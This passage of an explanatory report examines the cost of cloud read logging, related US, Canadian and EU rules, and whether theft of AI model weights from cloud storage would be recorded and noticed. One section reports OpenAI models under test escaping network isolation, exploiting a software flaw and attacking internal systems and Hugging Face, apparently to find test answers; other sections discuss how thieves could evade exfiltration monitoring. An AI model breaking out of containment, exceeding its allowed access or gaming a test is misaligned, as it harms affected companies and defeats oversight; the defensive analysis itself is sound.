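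The 17 agencies may still have been keeping many logs, because under OMB's *M-21-31* an agency stayed at the lowest level, "Not Effective", if even one of its components failed to keep the most important logs as required. The levels also covered many kinds of log besides read records. The result shows that agencies found logging hard to set up, which supports turning it on for them, but it also suggests that keeping large amounts of log data is itself a burden.

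### What it costs to record every read

A customer's monthly bill for read records has three parts:

**bill = (reads × price per entry) + (stored gigabytes × storage price) + cost of analysis**

AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events it delivers to a bucket. It offers no free allowance, stating that data events "always incur charges".

The table applies the formula to two buckets over a 30-day month. It assumes that each entry contains 2 KB of text and that compression reduces this to a fifth, the cautious end of the range AWS gives. The customer keeps six months of entries, as the Board recommended, and searches all of them once a month. Storage costs $0.023 per GB per month and searching costs $0.005 per GB, the prices AWS charges in CloudTrail Lake, its searchable log store.

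| | One million reads a day | Ten billion reads a day |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in a month | 30 million | 300 billion |
| Charge for entries | $30 | $300,000 |
| Storing six months of entries | $2 | $17,000 |
| Searching them once | Less than $1 | $4,000 |
| Monthly total | About $32 | About $320,000 |

The table leaves out staff costs. For the smaller bucket, an hour of an analyst's time would probably cost more than the records. For the larger bucket, searching the records every hour instead of once a month would cost more than the records themselves, unless the company searched only the newest ones.

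Google Cloud and Azure charge by the gigabyte for searchable logs, so the bill depends on the length of each entry. In 2025, Google's list price was $0.50 per GiB after a monthly allowance of 50 GiB, and Azure's standard price in its main US regions was about $2.30 per GB. Recording a million reads a day, at 2 KB per entry, would have cost about $3 a month at Google and $130 at Azure. Ten billion reads a day would have cost about $280,000 and $1.4 million a month, before any volume discount. These prices included only about a month's storage. Azure customers could pay much less by sending the logs to ordinary storage, where they are harder to search.

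Customers can avoid most of the cost by choosing what to log. Suppose a company has both buckets in the table, and the busy one holds product photographs while the quiet one holds contracts. AWS would charge $300,030 a month for log entries from both buckets, but $30 if the company logged only the contracts.

If the contracts and photographs share a bucket, the company can log only requests for files whose names start with a given prefix, such as "contracts/". AWS says that filtering this way and leaving out frequent requests of little value can reduce costs significantly.

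But filtering works only if the company knows where its sensitive files are. If an employee exports the customer list to an unlogged folder called "temp/" and a thief finds it there, the log will contain no record of the theft. An on-by-default rule protects customers from this kind of mistake, though every exemption that saves money weakens that protection.

### When the records are worth their price

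Read records are worth buying if their yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of needing them multiplied by the loss they would prevent. The smaller bucket costs about $384 a year to log. If the company has a 1% chance each year of an intrusion in which the records would matter, they are worth buying if they would save it at least $38,400 when that happens. A company could easily save that much if the records spared it from hiring investigators for several weeks or notifying thousands of people unnecessarily.

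The yearly bill for the larger bucket is about $3.8 million, so at the same 1% chance, the records would have to save the company $384 million. Few intrusions would be damaging enough for the records to save that much, especially if the bucket held photographs that anyone could see on the company's website. The 1% is only an illustration, but whatever the chance, the larger bucket's records would have to save 10,000 times as much as the smaller bucket's.

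These sums use the prices that customers pay, but the argument for free records depends on what the records cost providers, which the large providers don't publish. AWS's prices seem only loosely related to its costs. AWS gives customers one copy of their management events free, but charges $2 per 100,000 events for each further copy, 20 times its price for data events. It gives away the kind of record that it prices higher, probably because most customers produce far fewer management events than data events.

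AWS also provides server access logs for free, and both AWS and Microsoft examine reads for customers of their threat-detection services. So producing some kind of record can't be prohibitively expensive for every bucket. Storage accounts for only about 5% of the larger bill in the table, even at the prices customers pay. Most of the rest is the charge for producing and delivering entries, and outsiders can't tell how much of that charge is profit.

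Providers also have the advantage of needing to change a default only once, while every customer has to find and change the setting separately. The Secure by Design guide argues more generally that small and medium-sized organisations lack the expertise, money and time to secure products themselves, while investments by a relatively small number of manufacturers reach all of their customers.

### Objections to recording everything

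#### Too many entries

tecRacer explains AWS's default by saying that logging every read would hugely increase the volume of logs and bring little benefit in most cases. The US National Security Agency takes a similar view of logging in general. According to NSA's *Logs for Effective Threat Hunting*, organisations can't realistically log, organise and analyse everything, because of the operating cost. But the agency also warns that providers may leave critical logs off by default.

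The US government has changed its own policy partly for this reason. On 22 May 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded M-21-31 and issued new rules. Vought (2026) wrote in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* that keeping vast quantities of log data without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. This is good evidence against telling customers to store everything themselves, but weaker evidence against the Board's proposal, in which the provider would store the records and the customer would search them only when necessary.

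Google already records data access by default in BigQuery, so a provider can set different defaults for different services. It could also set different defaults for different buckets, for example by recording reads for every private bucket but not for public ones, where reads are often numerous and mostly harmless. Customers with a very busy private bucket could turn the records off after seeing a warning. But buckets that their owners had made public by mistake would still have no records.

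Summaries would also reduce the volume. AWS sells five-minute summaries of data events that show trends such as how often programs access data and which actions they use most. Customers pay for these on top of the full records, so the summaries don't save them money. A provider could give everyone a free summary listing each identity and the number of files it read. That might reveal a sudden mass download, but it wouldn't tell a company whose records the thief had taken.

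#### Records nobody examines

Most organisations that had Microsoft's mail log didn't study it in detail, and the State Department noticed Storm-0558 only because it had written its own detection rule. Free records alone would therefore not lead to many more detections. A company with no security staff would have the evidence of a theft but might never look at it.

The objection is weaker once a company discovers an intrusion, because even a small company then has a reason to search logs it has never looked at, or to hire someone who can. The logs must already exist by then, so the default matters more than the price for a customer who has never thought about logging. Retention matters for the same reason. Six months of records would have covered the LastPass theft, which the security team learned of about 11 weeks after it began, but not an intrusion discovered after a year.

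Vought's new rules measure separately how long an agency keeps its logs and how many of its logging requirements produce alerts that staff can act on. At the first level above zero, alerts may cover less than half of the requirements. Agencies have to reach the third level, where alerts cover at least 70%. A provider could meet Recommendation 10 in full without helping its customers reach that figure.

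#### Privacy

Read records also show what people do. They might show that a manager opened an employee's medical file late at night, or that someone in the legal department has been reading about a company their employer plans to buy. File names alone can reveal secrets. If providers recorded all reads by default, many companies would hold six months of such information about their staff without having decided to collect it.

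An intruder could also use the log to find valuable files. A file that only three executives ever open is probably worth stealing.

Providers can reduce these risks by deleting entries on schedule and limiting who can see them, as Google does by requiring a separate role to view most Data Access logs. In the new federal rules, Vought tells CISA to give agencies guidance on protecting sensitive log data and preventing logs from capturing or exposing data illegally. Even with these measures, an employee's privacy still conflicts with the employer's security, and companies in some countries may have to consult staff before monitoring them.

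On the other hand, the records help protect the people whose data a company stores. A hospital can use them to check whether staff have looked at a celebrity's file, and a patient may care more about that than about the privacy of the person who opened it. Including the provider's own access, as the Board does, also improves privacy, since customers can't otherwise check how often a provider's engineers look at their data. Microsoft sells its closest equivalent, Customer Lockbox, as an extra.

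#### Everyone pays

If providers stop charging for read records, they will probably recover the cost through other prices. A small firm with one rarely read bucket could then be paying for the logs of a company with ten billion reads a day. Customers with very busy buckets would also have no reason to filter out useless entries.

The Secure by Design guide accepts that security features cost money, but argues that every customer should share the cost, as car buyers do with seatbelts and airbags. It notes that manufacturers don't usually charge extra for keeping a service available or preserving data accurately. It also rejects the argument that few customers ask for these features, on the grounds that not all customers understand the benefits and few will call to complain.

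The comparison with seatbelts works better for the smaller bucket. Every car needs roughly the same number of seatbelts, but one customer may need 10,000 times as many log entries as another. A free allowance would deal with most of this difference. If AWS gave every customer 30 million read records a month, it would forgo at most $30 per customer each month at its current prices, and heavy users would still have a reason to be selective about what they log. An allowance would not satisfy the Board's wording, which covers all access to business data, but it would give most small customers what the Board wanted for them. The provider would need to keep recording after the allowance ran out, or warn the customer, because an intruder could otherwise use up the allowance with harmless requests before stealing data.

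### What the rules require in 2026

It is unclear whether the task force in Recommendation 10 ever met or produced a standard. S3, Google Cloud Storage and Azure still do not log reads of stored files by default, so if the task force agreed on anything like the Board's minimum, the three largest providers have not applied it to their main storage services.

US federal agencies must keep records of access to data, but this requirement doesn't apply to the companies that sell them cloud services. Vought's memorandum, M-26-14, requires agencies to collect logs that identify items that someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and that help establish how much data an incident affected. It covers systems that contractors run for agencies, but exempts national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems. An agency that keeps files in S3 would therefore need some form of read logging,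 but the memorandum doesn't prohibit AWS from charging for it.

Under the main text of the new requirements, agencies must keep their logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. M-21-31 had generally required 12 months of readily available storage and a further 18 months in an archive. But an agency could meet every deadline in the new scoring system and still fall short of the six-month minimum. The deadlines cover only the first three levels. The third level requires three months of searchable logs, and only the fourth requires six.

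Those deadlines depend on a technical guide that CISA was due to publish by 20 August 2026. If CISA published it that day, agencies have until 18 December to reach the first level and until 6 July 2027 to reach the third. The guide could also affect which reads agencies log, because Vought wants them to focus on their most valuable and sensitive systems.

The US government has more direct influence over providers through FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP's Revision 5 rules required providers to support agencies in complying with M-21-31. Vought's new memorandum rescinds M-21-31 without mentioning FedRAMP, so it doesn't make clear what providers now have to support. FedRAMP approval also hasn't guaranteed free records. Microsoft's cloud services for government had approval while the company still sold MailItemsAccessed only with its most expensive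 licences.

Canada's government requires logging on its own cloud systems, but the logs it lists do not include reads of stored files. Its *Logging and Monitoring* names sign-ins, changes to access privileges and cloud platform settings, and the creation of new resources. Apart from sign-ins, these are mostly the management events that the large clouds already record automatically.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further in one respect, because it binds manufacturers. Where a product's risks make it relevant, the product must record and monitor internal activity, including access to data, and must let the user opt out, which implies that recording is on by default. The Act doesn't set a retention period or require manufacturers to provide the records free. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

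The Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. It covers a cloud service only if the product's manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If a company sells a security camera with an app that fetches video from the company's own cloud software, the Act covers that software, but it generally doesn't cover a storage bucket that a business rents from AWS to store its contracts. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report serious incidents.

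## Would the theft of model weights from a cloud bucket be recorded and noticed?

By default, the large clouds would not record the reads if a thief used a stolen credential to copy an AI model's weights from a bucket. The leading AI developers have probably turned on read logging for their main copies of the weights, because it costs very little compared with a model, but none has published enough for outsiders to confirm this. Noticing the theft would be harder than recording it, because a developer's own servers may send hundreds of millions of read requests for the same files every day.

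### The argument that a theft could go unseen

The argument has four premises:

1. AI developers keep their models' weights in cloud object storage.
2. The cloud doesn't record reads there unless the developer turns on logging.
3. A thief with a valid credential can copy the weights using only ordinary reads.
4. Nothing else would raise an alarm.

These premises need to hold for only one copy of the weights. A developer may guard its main copy well but forget about another in a test bucket. *Picking AI’s brain*, a guide from the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists extra copies without monitoring or proper oversight as one way weights can be stolen.

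Known leaks are weak evidence of how often weights are stolen from cloud buckets. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It refers to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The public learned of both leaks because copies appeared online. Meta was already sharing its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers, so neither case shows whether the logs on a private bucket would reveal a theft. A thief who wanted to run a model secretly would have no reason to post it, so the theft would be missing from any public list of leaks.

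### Where developers keep their weights

Cloud companies recommend object storage for model weights. Snyder, writing for DigitalOcean, calls it a great fit for the unchanging master copies of models. DigitalOcean sells object storage, so it isn't a neutral source, but the advice is conventional. Snyder recommends a network file share for training and shared datasets. The same weights could therefore be in a bucket, on a file share and on the disks of the servers that run the model. The bucket's log would cover only reads from the bucket.

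In a June 2024 description of its research infrastructure, OpenAI said that it kept research model weights in Azure storage accounts and that granting access to them required approval from more than one person. This suggests object storage but doesn't prove it, because an Azure storage account can hold file shares as well as blobs. OpenAI has since rented computing from several other clouds, and it hasn't said where it keeps its weights now.

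Not every developer relies entirely on a rented cloud. Google trains its models in its own data centres, where the defaults that Google Cloud sets for customers needn't apply, and other developers own some of their machines. Whether a theft would be noticed also doesn't matter for models whose developers have published the weights, because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

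### Whether developers have turned on the logs

The best objection to this argument is that a serious developer would have changed the default. AWS tells customers to log data events for any bucket that holds business-critical data, which clearly includes weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. Logging every read in the busy example below would cost about $7,500 a month at AWS's price, and no company that had considered the question would leave such expensive weights unlogged to save that amount.

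Encryption can also create a record of access as a side effect. If an S3 customer encrypts files with a key held in AWS's Key Management Service, S3 has to call that service to decrypt a file when someone reads it. CloudTrail treats these decryption requests as management events, which it logs by default. A developer that had never turned on data events might therefore still find entries showing that a stolen credential had caused S3 to decrypt the weights. These entries may be missing or incomplete, because customers can exclude such high-volume events from a trail, and a common cost-saving option removes most of them by making S3 reuse a key for many files in a bucket.

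However, organisations with valuable data have often lacked the records they needed, including Storm-0558's victims and the owners of many sensitive buckets. These organisations were not AI developers, whose security teams know that other people want their weights.

The objection is therefore strong for a bucket that everyone at the company knows about, but weaker for a copy that a researcher made for a past experiment in a project where nobody set up logging. A developer can reduce this risk by turning on read logging for all its accounts instead of for chosen buckets, though this also records a great deal of harmless traffic.

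### What a stolen credential is enough for

S3 and competing storage services have no special request for copying a model, so a thief with a valid credential sends the same kind of request as the company's servers do.

Developers can make the credential less useful. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had connected its weight storage privately to its own environment to reduce the storage's exposure to the internet, so a thief would probably need access to one of OpenAI's machines as well as a key. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said that access to weights required authorisation from two people.

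RAND also suggests that employees use models through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, and it includes such interfaces in the third of its five security levels. Employees use weights often, but most uses, such as sending a model test questions, don't require being able to read the whole file. These interfaces would greatly reduce the number of people whose credentials were worth stealing.

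The number can't reach zero, because the servers that run the model have to load all of its weights. A thief who takes over one of those servers doesn't need to steal an engineer's key or get two people's approval. RAND's researchers identified about 40 ways to attack model weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Only some of these would involve ordinary reads from a bucket.

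### An illustrative theft of two terabytes

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the developer stores each one in two bytes. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any particular company.

**1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes**

If a program fetches the file in 8-megabyte pieces, copying it once takes 250,000 requests. On a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the download would take about 27 minutes.

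Suppose the developer's servers load the weights from the bucket 1,000 times a day, as servers restart or the company adds more. With read logging on, the log gains 250 million entries on an ordinary day. On the day of the theft it gains 250.25 million, so the theft accounts for about 0.1% of that day's entries.

A detection rule that counts reads would miss the theft, because demand for the model varies from day to day by far more than the 0.1% the theft adds. If half a percent of requests fail and the servers repeat them, the retries alone add 1.25 million log entries, five times as many as the theft. A thief could also spread the download over 30 days and add only about 8,300 entries a day.

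Whether a theft stands out in the bucket's log depends on how often servers load the weights from the bucket. Many developers probably keep copies closer to their servers to avoid fetching two terabytes from the bucket each time. If the servers load from the bucket only twice a day, a theft adds 50% to the day's entries, which even a crude count would reveal. But the thief could instead take the weights from one of the closer copies, and the bucket's log would not record it.

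### Who reads, and where the data goes

A better rule checks who is reading the weights rather than the total number of reads. In the example, the 1,000 daily loads all come from servers that use one credential and connect from known addresses. A read by anyone else is unusual, however few requests they send. The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi rule applied much the same idea to applications reading mail.

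The table shows how well this works for four versions of the theft, assuming that the developer has turned on read logging.

| How the thief gets the weights | What the read records show | What could reveal the theft |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's key, used from outside the company | An unusual identity and an unusual address | The first request |
| The servers' credential, used from outside | The usual identity and an unusual address | The first request |
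| The servers' credential, used on one of the servers | The usual identity and address | Data leaving the server |
| A copy to the thief's own bucket in the same cloud | The identity and, in some logs, the destination | An unfamiliar destination |

The third version is the hardest to catch because every field in the read records is normal. The developer could compare reads with restarts and investigate any server that loaded all the weights without having restarted. But the thief could wait for a restart, or copy the weights from the server's memory after a legitimate load, which requires no extra reads from the bucket.

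To detect a thief in that position, the developer has to monitor data leaving the server. The thief must move two terabytes off it, and the read log doesn't record that transfer.

### Limits on outgoing data

Even without data-access logs, the theft might raise an alarm, and the best reason to think so is the size of the weights. Two terabytes would be much harder to hide in other traffic than a stolen password, which can be hidden in almost any. RAND expects the size of the weights to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes the same point and contrasts weights with the emails and source code that companies usually protect.

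Suppose a developer lets no more than 100 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights. Copying out the full model would then take 20 days, and the security team would have that long to notice. The thief could shorten this by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the model would shrink to 500 gigabytes and take five days to copy out, though it would probably perform slightly worse.

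A single limit for the whole company may not work, because a popular model produces a lot of text. A trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, at about four bytes each, would come to four terabytes, twice the size of the weights. A limit on each server is more useful. If 1,000 servers share the work, each sends about four gigabytes of answers a day, so one that sends two terabytes is sending 500 times its usual amount.

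At least two large developers have said publicly that they use controls of this kind. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had limited the rate at which data could leave the computing environments that held its weights and could block suspicious traffic. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research environment could send data only to approved internet destinations.

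In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a system that stores software packages, and went on to attack OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and another company. The models were apparently looking for the answers to a test, not for weights, but a thief could also use an approved route out of a closed environment if the software that guards it has a flaw.

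OpenAI's planned response includes network and access protections across its research systems, confined execution of programs, regular automated security testing, and better monitoring and alerting. These measures are also sensible against weight theft.

A developer also has the indirect evidence described earlier, such as traffic totals, bills and alerts from threat-detection services. A theft of two terabytes would be easier to see there than a theft of a hundred contracts. But in the worked example, the servers already pull 2,000 terabytes a day from the bucket, so the theft would raise the bucket's own total by only 0.1%. To spot it in traffic totals, the developer would need figures for traffic leaving the cloud or the server.

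### The signing key as a precedent

No public case shows how a large developer discovered, or failed to discover, the theft of weights from its private bucket. The closest precedent is the Microsoft signing key that Storm-0558 used in 2023. The key was a small, valuable secret, copying it left the original in place, and Microsoft couldn't tell from its logs how or when it was stolen.

The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. After the intrusion, the company drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had obtained it, ranging from an insider copying the key when it was created to an adversary using a quantum computer. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still investigating, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

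In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft believed Storm-0558 had taken the dump through an engineer's account that the group had broken into in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the announcement until March 2024. The Board found that Microsoft had no logs showing the key in a crash dump or leaving in one.

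The missing records mattered because a company that doesn't know how a thief got in can't tell whether it has closed the gap. The Board also considered it unresolved whether Storm-0558 had taken other keys or sensitive data.

The comparison between a signing key and model weights is limited. A key takes up a few kilobytes at most, and two terabytes of weights is roughly a billion times larger, so the theft of weights is easier to detect as it happens.

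Once the weights have been copied, the theft is harder to detect than Storm-0558's use of a Microsoft signing key. Storm-0558 could use the key only by presenting forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, which left the traces that the State Department found. Someone with stolen weights can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer again, so a developer that misses the copying may have no later chance to detect the theft.

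In Recommendation 5, the Board said cloud providers should log all access to their identity systems, to other systems whose loss would compromise a whole environment, and to any private keys stored in these systems. It said providers should analyse the logs continuously for unauthorised activity by insiders or outsiders, and keep them for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires. Some high-value logs may deserve to be kept for at least ten years.

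For the 2016 key, which Microsoft invalidated in June 2023, this would have meant keeping the earliest entries for around nine years.

The recommendation doesn't cover AI developers' weights, but a developer could adopt the same rule. If it used the model in the worked example for three years, the read records would take up about 110 terabytes, assuming the same entry size and compression as in the earlier cost estimate. Storing them all would cost about $2,500 a month. The records would then outlast an intruder's head start of several years, unlike the 90-day record of management events.

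### What Hugging Face could establish in July 2026

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's account of the attack shows how much an investigator's ability to say what data an intruder read depends on which logs survive.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. The company was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any customers' or partners' data. Eleven days later, its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reported that the intruder had accessed only five datasets of customer content and that the only customer records it had read were operational metadata about searches. No other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

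This precision came partly from luck, because most victims never see an intruder's own logs. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs on an outside machine it had used as a base, according to the timeline's summary, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face obtained those logs while trying to stop the intrusion, then matched them with records from its own platform.

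The platform records named in the summary come from dataset-processing machines and Hugging Face's API, not from a storage bucket. They may have been enough in this case, because investigators could read the intruder's commands one by one. A thief who used a stolen key to go straight to a bucket might have left no record on those machines.

Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if the logs investigators reviewed show no bulk extraction, something may still have left the company. Likewise, when a developer says it has no evidence that anyone took its weights, outsiders need to know whether it kept records in which a theft would have appeared.

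### What standards ask of access logging

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, ranging from defence against amateurs to defence against a government's top-priority operation. One of its main recommendations is that developers keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. This would cover a copy in a forgotten test bucket as well as those in the main one. Monitoring presumably requires a record of who reads the weights, and a person or system to examine it.

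The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit. It asks developers to keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, to control and monitor access on all of those devices, and to set alerts for when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. A developer that did all this would have a record of reads and a detection rule for each stored copy of the weights. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

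Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to set out how well Google should protect models with particular dangerous capabilities. This gives outsiders a target to compare with, but it isn't evidence that Google has reached it.

Estimates of which RAND security levels developers have reached are informal. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are finishing the second level or settling into the third, and that a few may have begun on the fourth, but adds that nobody has stated this publicly. In a later report on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, RAND says that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels. RAND's caution is justified because the companies haven't disclosed enough for anyone to check.

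The large developers have not published:

- whether they log every read of every copy of their weights
- how many copies exist, and how many people and programs can read them
- how long they keep the read records
- how much data can leave before an alert goes off
- whether their security teams have noticed staged thefts, and how quickly

They have a reasonable excuse for withholding some of this, because a thief who knew that an alert went off at 100 gigabytes would take 90. The excuse is weaker for the first and third items, because saying that the company logs all reads and keeps the records for five years would help a thief very little and might deter one.

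Developers' statements tend to concern outsiders' access. VentureBeat quotes an OpenAI statement that the company offers its most capable models through a programming interface so that the weights "remain controlled". An interface keeps customers from downloading the weights, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone stole an employee's credential.

### When the cloud provider hosts the weights

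Many companies use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that runs models from several developers. The weights for such a service have to be on AWS's machines, in accounts that AWS controls.

According to AWS's Bedrock documentation, after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software into an account that the Bedrock team owns. The developer has no access to that account or to Bedrock's logs. AWS presents this as a way to keep customers' prompts private from developers. But it also means that if someone copied the weights out of that account, the developer would have no record of the reads, though AWS might.

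The developer would then have to rely on AWS to notice and report the theft, much as the Commerce Department relied on Microsoft in 2023. AWS may well monitor these accounts more closely than most developers could, and it has good reason to, since losing a partner's model would badly hurt its business. A contract could also require AWS to share its logs, but neither company has published the relevant terms.

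The Board's proposed minimum standard covers a provider's own access to customers' data. It may not help here, because in Bedrock the developer is AWS's supplier as well as its customer, and the Board wasn't writing about suppliers.

Each additional cloud that hosts a model adds another set of copies of the weights, with a separate log. A developer that logs all access to its own bucket could correctly report that nobody had stolen the weights from it, even if someone had stolen a copy through a partner.

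### Duties to report a theft

Three sets of rules require or ask developers to report some thefts of weights. In each, the deadline period starts when the developer learns of the theft.

| | What it says about stolen weights | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the developer becomes aware |
| California's SB 53 | Covers theft that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident |
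| New York's RAISE Act | As first passed, covered theft that showed an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on 1 March and the developer finds out on 1 October. Under the EU Code, the developer's first report would be due by 6 October, seven months after the theft. If the developer never found out, it would not have broken any reporting deadline.

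California's law, in force since January 2026, doesn't require a developer that discovers a theft to report it as a critical safety incident if the developer knows of no resulting death or injury. To connect a later injury with the theft, somebody would have to show that whoever caused the injury had used the stolen model. This could be very difficult if the developer didn't know that anyone had a copy.

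New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a broader test that didn't require an injury. In that version, the 72-hour reporting period could also start when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Read records matter a good deal under that test, because a run of strange reads could give a developer grounds for that belief well before it had proof. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

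Incident-reporting rules give developers a reason not to log access. A company that logs every read and investigates anything unusual will find more to report than one that keeps no records, and its reports may embarrass it. The EU Code partly offsets this by asking for access monitoring as well as incident reports. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft, but it lets them redact details to protect their security, so the published version needn't show whether they log reads.
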